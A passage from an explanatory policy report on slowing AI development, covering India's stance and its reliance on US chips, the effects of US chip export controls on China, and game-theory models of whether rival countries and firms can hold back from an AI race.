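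On 21 September, sources in the IT ministry said India had no reason to pause its research because "we are not at the frontier end of it". They added that India aimed to build applications and models that work for its people, not necessarily frontier models. They took safety seriously, and said they were tightening the rules for reporting incidents in which AI agents exceed their tasks (Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026)).

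This position makes sense if the danger comes only from the most capable models. It would be less convincing if India built one, and the ministry did not say how capable a model would have to be to change its answer.

Others in India had different reasons for continuing. Ravi Venkatesan, who founded a research institute on work and development, told CNA that restraint at home would not stop foreign companies from selling AI to Indian customers, and would only keep Indian firms and workers from sharing in the gains. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar called AI a "weapon system" and wanted India to speed up so that it could defend itself. Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, thought a worldwide pause unlikely but did not want India to match American spending. Kumari reports in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* that Vembu would put the money into basic research across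 many fields.

Some people also support restraint. Mithun MK argued that India should campaign for a temporary and verifiable pause, because countries without frontier labs will have to live with the consequences of what other countries' labs build. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs an AI education firm, favoured wide adoption of AI but wanted to slow its use in areas such as hiring, credit and health care, where errors can do permanent harm. None of these people expected India to overtake the United States during a slowdown.

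### Dependence on American supply

India buys its advanced chips abroad, runs much of its AI on American cloud services and uses mostly foreign models. ChatGPT has more than 100 million Indian users, according to Mint's *The great compute buildout*. Pratyush Kumar says India uses a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them (Business Today's *Sarvam AI targets global inference players with Token Factory*).

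American chip rules are aimed mainly at China but have also affected India. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, while India, in the middle group, had a national limit equal to roughly 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027. Small orders did not count towards the limit, and approved companies could get separate allowances. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. The limit was close to the size of India's public pool of chips in 2026, so it might have hindered the building of a large Indian cluster.

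Relations then improved. In a joint trade statement in February 2026, the two governments promised to increase trade in GPUs and other data-centre equipment. At the summit that month, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure the supply of chips and other materials for AI. These arrangements made India a preferred partner but did not guarantee it access to American models. The June order that cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models covered Indians too. Vembu responded that "globalisation is dead". Rhodium Group expects New Delhi to demand reliable access to frontier models in return for closer alignment with Washington.

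### If the West slowed but kept supplying India

If American labs stopped training stronger models for a year but kept selling their current ones, Indian companies would have that year to use them in software services, farm advice or small businesses without having to adapt to a new model every few months. They would wait longer for better models, but so would their foreign competitors. Some kinds of slowdown would even give India more access to AI. For example, one proposal by the AI Futures Project would require American labs to devote all their compute to customers, leaving more capacity to sell to India. Mint's *Why are AI pioneers suddenly calling to slow down the race?* predicts no immediate effect on India unless access to AI becomes restricted.

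A slowdown elsewhere would do little for India's own frontier ambitions. If the frontier stayed at Grok 4's compute, and Indian developers increased theirs fivefold every year from the upper limit for Sarvam 105B, they would need about 2.6 years to close the 66-fold gap (ln 66 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 2.6). Anthropic's six-week delay is very short by comparison. Better methods could shorten the time, and so could building on Chinese labs' open-weight models, but a developer that depends on its rivals' latest models cannot easily get ahead of them. If only the West stopped, China would be best placed to take the lead.

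### If the slowdown restricted supply

A slowdown could also bring tighter control over who may use American technology. If the United States withheld only its newest models, Indian users would switch to open-weight ones. Sarvam already sells access to models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, which it runs on its own chips in India. Users would lose some months of progress, but most of their programs would keep working. The loss could be more serious for India's software services industry, which earns about $315 billion a year. Its foreign clients expect faster and cheaper work, and could move contracts to competitors with better tools.

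Indian model builders might benefit, because customers would have a stronger reason to buy from a domestic supplier. Within days of the June order, Sarvam raised $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Such deals normally take longer than that to negotiate, so the order probably didn't cause the investment, but it did support Sarvam's argument that India needs its own models.

Restricting chips would hurt both groups. The chips already in India would keep working, but Sarvam could not easily expand its training, and Indian factories cannot yet make a substitute for the most advanced GPUs. The government has approved 12 semiconductor projects, but they will not end India's dependence on imported GPUs soon. Restrictions would therefore give India more reason to build its own frontier model while making it harder to build.

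### What would make India matter to a frontier race

An Indian developer would need several hundred thousand modern chips in connected clusters, and investors willing to risk billions of dollars before its model earned anything. It would also need steady power. India has plenty of cheap solar electricity, but only during the day, and Rhodium Group found that the country wasted 11% of its solar output in the second quarter of 2026 because the grid could not carry it. The developer would have to offer top researchers enough money and compute to stay or return, and attract enough paying customers to finance the next model. If Sarvam's trillion-parameter model came within a year of the frontier in independent evaluations, the estimates here would be too pessimistic.

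India could influence the race sooner by hosting chips. Over the past year, companies have promised more than $300 billion for Indian data centres, partly because of a long tax holiday. Foreign cloud companies will use much of the capacity. According to Rhodium Group, Chinese developers short of chips will also want to rent some of it, and American export controls still leave gaps for such remote use. A slowdown agreement that ignored data centres in India could therefore let American or Chinese labs keep training there, even if no Indian company came close to the frontier.

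## What have chip export controls done to China's AI development?

American export controls have probably left China's AI companies with much less compute than they would otherwise have. At the end of 2025, China had between a twentieth and an eighth of the world's AI computing power, depending on whether the count includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. However, perhaps a third of the compute inside China arrived illegally. The controls have also strengthened Chinese chipmakers in their home market and led China to retaliate, so their long-term effect is still disputed.

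### Why chips are the point of leverage

Governments find it hard to keep AI research inside their borders. Labs publish methods, researchers change jobs, and anyone can copy an open-weight model. Advanced chips are easier to control because they are physical goods from a few suppliers.

Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, design most of the world's leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of these chips. An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's HBM. Chipmaking machines come mainly from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon.

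American rules cover chips made abroad with American technology, so the US government can forbid TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of such chips. Huawei therefore depends on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that cannot buy the best chipmaking machines. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million.

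### From the A100 to the H20

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security banned exports to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's 2020 A100 (McGuire 2025, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). The rule covered only chips that reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did AI calculations about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands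 of them, according to SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise*.

A year later BIS closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the limit on data exchange, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was now enough to bring a chip under the ban. It also added a limit on performance density (TPP divided by the area of the silicon), which stopped designers from replacing one banned chip with several small ones. The rule also covered Chinese-owned companies outside China and required licences for shipments to about 40 countries.

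Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the controls. It had a TPP of only 2,368 but moved data in and out of memory quickly, which made it better suited to running a finished model than to training one. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s.

In December 2024, BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies had expected this. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports that they stockpiled 13 million stacks, including seven million that Samsung shipped in the month before the restrictions. The stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

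The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped chip sales to India and many other countries and, for the first time, controlled exports of model weights. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". The Trump administration never enforced it and formally repealed it in November 2026.

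### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales by requiring a licence for them. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Trump said Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales of high-end chips to China, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). China, which by then had its own objections, restricted H20 imports.

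In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, sets out the terms. The bureau previously presumed that it would refuse a licence, but it now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

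Few of these sales seem to have gone through. In May 2026, American officials approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but Forkast reports that the deals stalled because Chinese regulators had not cleared them. In November, Nvidia told investors that it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

### Closing the rental gap in November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese lab that could not buy the best chips could often rent them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that selling computing power as a service was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese lab use them over the internet.

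On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, BIS published a rule against this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. Linked data centres count as one towards this limit. Data centres that already have the chips also need permission before giving a Chinese company that much access. The rule requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of smuggling, but exempts American companies that file monthly reports.

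Twelve million TPP equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, repeating the training of Grok 4 on that many would take

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁹ seconds,

or more than 50 years. The limit thus leaves room for small projects but not for frontier training. A Chinese company might still rent just under the limit from many unconnected data centres. That would work for running finished models, but a large training run needs fast links between its chips.

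The rule took effect on 19 November, but data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify. Any effect on Chinese models will therefore take months to appear.

### The bills before Congress

Three bills would turn parts of this policy into law and extend it.

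- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access. The version introduced in the House would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a means of tracking advanced chips sent abroad, so that they could not quietly end up in China.
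- The Match Act deals with chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and would then impose the restrictions on foreign companies themselves.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott became the last of the key lawmakers to agree to put all three into the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures are likely to become law, but as of 4 December neither chamber had voted on the final text. Negotiators had softened the Match Act, which now requires ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than banning such servicing outright. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

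Nvidia successfully lobbied against a similar measure in 2025. The politics changed in autumn 2026, largely because of the scandal over smuggled chips.

### How much compute China has

Three estimates of China's share of AI compute differ mainly in what they include.

| Estimate | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented ones | Just over 5% |
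| Epoch AI, chip imports | Chips that ended up in each country since 2022, from customs records and Chinese production | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk | Owned, smuggled and rented chips | About 12.5% |

The first figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which also found that China's share had fallen over time. The second estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, puts the American share at 72%, about seven times China's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range is 9% to 24% of the same world total of 20 million. ChinaTalk estimates that most of China's compute comes from domestic chipmakers and from renting abroad.

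Chinese AI companies' smaller revenue might explain part of China's low share, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, so they might have bought fewer chips even in an open market. But before the controls, China accounted for 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. If Chinese customers still bought that share of Nvidia's output, they would receive the equivalent of about 5 million H100s in 2026, more than five times as much computing power as Huawei will produce.

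Chinese developers' own accounts also suggest they are short of chips. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. It tried to train another model, R2, on Huawei's chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Abandoning a Chinese supplier was embarrassing and politically awkward, so the switch is good evidence of a real problem, even if developers may exaggerate a shortage in their statements to excuse a late or disappointing model.

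### What Huawei can produce

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million far more powerful ones. Huawei's output will be equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia started shipping in 2022.

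Memory is the main bottleneck. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on the foreign stockpile, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. Without foreign HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Huawei's earlier chips also relied on logic dies made abroad. TSMC, knowingly or not, made nearly three million of them for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in breach of the controls, so Huawei's production in those years is weak evidence of what China can make by itself.

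Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans to link 8,192 in a single system, compared with Nvidia's 72, although chips that are far apart in such a large system exchange data more slowly. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia still has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's AI data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

Others are more optimistic about China. *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum, puts Chinese HBM only one product generation behind and forecasts the next generation in 2027. Even if that is right, the gap may not close soon, because a factory that can make a type of memory may still take years to make enough of it. Epoch AI found that Huawei would produce less in 2030 than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028, even in an optimistic scenario where 18 times as much silicon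 goes into Chinese HBM as at the end of 2026.

### Smuggled chips

Nobody has records of all the smuggled chips, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated their number in two ways. The first started from court cases and press investigations, which described chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s that had gone missing or gone to China by the end of 2025. The paper then lowered this figure for allegations that might be false and raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000 H100 equivalents. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by what each probably sold, which gave about 700,000. The two results should roughly agree, because a smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then find a buyer.

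Epoch AI's combined estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100 equivalents, about a third of China's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because investigators may have detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of the smuggling. Customs records offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

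Banned chips smuggled into China can sell for one and a half to two times the normal price, and buyers cannot easily return faulty ones. But the controls have failed to keep the best hardware out. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, including Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed China to buy.

### Jensen Huang's testimony

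On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). He said Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, whose machines then pass through several more owners, and that the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken the export rules.

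Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware and rented computing power to Chinese customers. Huang had admitted to an affair with one of its former executives, whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang does not believe this, and China's government rejects it. He said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but had stopped selling to it after it blocked some inspections. Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

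The testimony matters because Nvidia had an interest in playing down smuggling, and Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of previously denying there was any evidence of it (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang confirmed that smuggling happens but gave no number, so his testimony doesn't narrow Epoch AI's range. Three days before the hearing, the company announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can report where Nvidia's chips are. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

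### The case that controls widen the lead

McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that a country that cannot obtain many more chips each year falls behind even if its engineers are excellent, because the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. By McGuire's calculation, China cannot close the gap by making more of its own chips. Even if Huawei made a hundred times as many in 2027, it would still produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

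He also calculated that if the controls had been lifted, three million H200s imported in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. The four largest Chinese technology companies could then have built some of the world's biggest AI data centres.

These are convincing arguments that the controls reduce China's compute. It is harder to show that they have widened the lead in models, because Chinese labs can use distillation to get more from the chips they have. Epoch AI's estimate of an average seven-month lag covers 2023 to 2025, after the first controls, and nobody can measure what the lag would have been without them. McGuire's argument depends on Chinese labs eventually running out of ways to compensate for having less compute.

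### The case that controls backfire

Nvidia and AMD argue that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitors. The companies want to sell more chips, but the Chinese market has moved as they predicted. Chinese firms supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Forkast puts Nvidia's share in 2026 at 8%. Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer, raised 8 billion yuan in December 2025, and its shares rose fivefold on the first day of trading.

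Extra customers could also improve Chinese chips. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's, partly because leading labs have spent years finding faults in Nvidia's. If Chinese labs have to use Huawei's chips, they will find faults that Huawei can fix. Epoch AI thinks this could make the chips improve faster than their specifications suggest, but notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

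However, China would probably have tried to replace American chips anyway. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argues that China wants to own every layer of the technology, just as it kept Google out to build its own internet companies. In support of this view, Chinese regulators held up purchases of the H20 and H200 when Washington offered them. McGuire believes the regulators were bargaining for better chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* describes a dilemma between protecting Chinese chipmakers and keeping Chinese AI companies competitive. On either explanation, allowing more American exports would not by itself end China's drive for self-sufficiency.

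China's retaliation is easier to document. The day after Washington announced its HBM controls in December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons makers need. On 30 September 2025, BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Nine days later, China announced sweeping licence requirements for rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, motors and missiles. China refines most of the world's supply. Both governments then suspended their new rules for a year. The BIS suspension began on 10 November as part of the trade negotiations, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). China had also restricted rare earths in April 2025 in response to American tariffs, so chip controls are only one cause of the dispute.

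The threat of retaliation can also weaken enforcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had been late to stop Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). If so, fear of retaliation gave the smugglers more time.

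It is less clear that the controls prevent cooperation. They are China's main grievance in discussions of AI safety, yet the Shenzhen summit went ahead three days after the November rule. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), the leaders agreed to extend their trade truce and talked about "minimum guardrails" for AI, but they made no progress on chips or rare earths. Bessent said afterwards that the chip restrictions would stay.

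### What would settle the dispute

The two sides make different predictions about Chinese production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2028 if it has only Chinese memory. If it made five million that year without smuggled parts, the controls would be holding China back much less than their supporters believe. This would not prove that the controls had caused the growth. To test that, researchers would have to compare chips with related products that the United States never restricted. If Chinese companies replaced foreign suppliers of those products just as quickly, China's national policy would be the better explanation.

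The rental rule allows an earlier test. If data centres abroad cut off Chinese labs in February 2027, and those labs then release weaker models than past trends predict while labs with their own chips do not, rented compute must have mattered. The comparison is needed because American labs strengthened their defences against distillation in the autumn of 2026, which should slow both groups.

A third piece of evidence would be whether orders for Huawei's chips fell after Beijing allowed large H200 purchases. If they did, Nvidia's argument would look stronger, but Chinese regulators have so far prevented purchases on that scale.

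Both sides could be right, because the controls may reduce China's compute until the early 2030s but leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards. In that case, people who expect the most dangerous AI within a few years are more likely to see the controls as a success than people who expect it in 20 years.

### What controls can do for a country that wants to slow down

A country that slows its own frontier development needs its rival to catch up more slowly, and chip controls can help with that. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. If China has a seventh of the American compute and its compute grows at that rate, it will reach today's American level in about 2.1 years (ln 7 ÷ ln 2.5). If smuggling supplies a third of China's compute and the United States had somehow stopped all of it, China would take about five months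 longer (ln 1.5 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.44 years).

These are delays in compute. Chinese models are delayed less because Chinese labs can copy and improve methods. The controls also work slowly, since chips already in China will run for years. A government that tightens the rules only when it decides to slow its own AI development therefore gains little at first.

The export rules don't require Chinese labs to be more careful with the compute they have. The H200 terms require the buyer to guard the chips and screen its customers, but not to test its models for dangerous abilities. A chip shortage may even make labs less careful, because safety monitoring like OpenAI's uses compute that a lab with few chips will find harder to spare. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights despite having far fewer chips than its American rivals.

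## Can one country slow down without being overtaken?

A country that leads in AI can slow down for a while before a rival passes it. If its lead is nine months and the rival keeps its pace, the leader can stop for nine months, or work at half speed for 18, before the rival catches up. The rival may also slow down. If each side believes that an unsafe system would harm whoever builds it, each has a reason to hold back, as long as it expects the other to do the same.

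Opponents of a slowdown usually put their case in a few words: if we slow down, they win. On 15 September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said there could be no moratorium on AI development without losing the competitive edge to China, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

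1. A country that slows down uses up its lead.
2. Its rival will not slow down in return.
3. The lead is so short that the rival will then reach the most powerful AI first.
4. Coming first brings an advantage so large and lasting that coming second is worse than the dangers of racing.
5. The winner will be able to control what it has built.

The conclusion depends on all of these assumptions. Neither country is overtaken if the rival slows down too, and building the system first brings no advantage if no one can control it.

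### How a race makes developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works safely with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

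A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All n teams then choose the same safety level and are equally likely to win. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

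(s × e) ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With five hostile teams (e = 1) and μ = 2, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2, which means that differences in skill can matter twice as much as dropping every precaution:

| Rivals and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
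|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two rivals, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five rivals, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five rivals, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Danger usually rises with the number of rival teams and the enmity between them. But extra rivals do not add danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

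More surprisingly, disaster is least likely in the model when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is only 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster, while a leader that is far ahead can be more careful.

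This result supports both people who want a larger American lead and people who want less hostility between the United States and China. The two aims can conflict, since chip controls may widen the lead while adding to China's grievances. Each team in the model chooses only once, so the model leaves out a possibility that is important to a slowdown, which is that a team could see a rival become more careful and respond.

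### A dilemma or a game of trust?

A simpler model has two countries, A and B, that each choose between slowing down and racing. In this table, A's payoff comes first:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If country B slows, country A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, although they could have had 3 each by slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify it as a central assumption of the case for racing, which they reject.

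Now suppose that a country racing alone might lose control of an unsafe system and suffer for it, so that its payoff falls from 4 to 2.5:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A races | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A now does better by slowing too, since 3 is more than 2.5. If B races, A still does better by racing. Both slowing and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, because neither country gains by changing course alone. Both countries prefer to slow together, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to slow.

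The payoffs also determine how much A must trust B before slowing is the better choice. If A puts the chance that B will slow at p, slowing is worth 3p + (1 − p) and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Slowing is better when p is more than two thirds. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) treats mutual restraint as far more valuable. In its example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. The paper concludes that states could rely on quite imperfect ways of checking on each other. But nobody has measured these payoffs, and a government that thinks disaster unlikely will believe it is in the prisoner's dilemma.

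*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of even a very large disaster would not deter countries from racing. A disaster would hit every country no matter who caused it, so the harm cancels out when a country compares moving first with moving second, leaving only the fear of coming second. This reasoning holds only if someone will build the dangerous system anyway. If restraint on both sides would prevent that, a country that races creates a risk that would not otherwise exist.

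Some developers talk as if they were in a game of trust. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes this exchange as the starting point for its model. The answers are weak evidence, though, because an executive gives up nothing by favouring a pause he doesn't expect.

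The evidence on whether China would race alone is mixed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute's main example, which is that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to work towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment shortly after the 2025 call to prohibit it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence before the United States, but warns that it might start to if Americans keep describing the competition as a race. Alibaba's plan does not establish what China's government would do, and that government could be hiding its intentions.

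Roussel and colleagues add the size of the lead to the game. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a state preferred to pause. States are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. When the gap is larger, the leader may pause out of self-interest while the follower races for a small chance to overtake a careful leader. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

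### When rivals can see each other stop

Real developers watch one another and react. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The further the leading technology advances, the greater the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. At some point, going further isn't worth the risk even for a firm whose rival has stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and want to stop too.

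This restraint can fail if firms learn of a rival's stop too slowly, and both may then race until disaster strikes. It also depends on how much each firm trusts the other's good sense. With little trust, rational firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or keep racing, and with high trust they almost never race forever. At moderate trust, detecting a stop faster can even do harm, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

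This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because their teams learn how strong their rivals are, while these firms learn whether a rival has stopped. A country that wants mutual restraint therefore has more reason to make its pauses visible than to publish its best results.

A later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and disaster can happen only while the most capable AI is ahead of it. Suppose racing raises both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety advances half as fast as AI does during a race. If the firms keep pace with safety, their profits grow by about 10% a year. Racing adds about ten percentage points to that growth, so both firms are better off slowing down together if the risk of disaster from racing is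 more than about 10% a year.

That alone doesn't make either firm slow down, but if the risk is high enough, both can hold back without an agreement. The follower races until it catches up. The leader goes a certain distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and close enough to the safe limit, both hold back. So letting a rival catch up isn't a mistake in this model, because the rival has its own reason to stop.

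Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. However, restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden. American labs sometimes conceal a new model for months, and the longer a firm can do this, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. The result also depends on both players seeing roughly the same risk, and American and Chinese officials may disagree about it.

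### Is coming first worth the risk?

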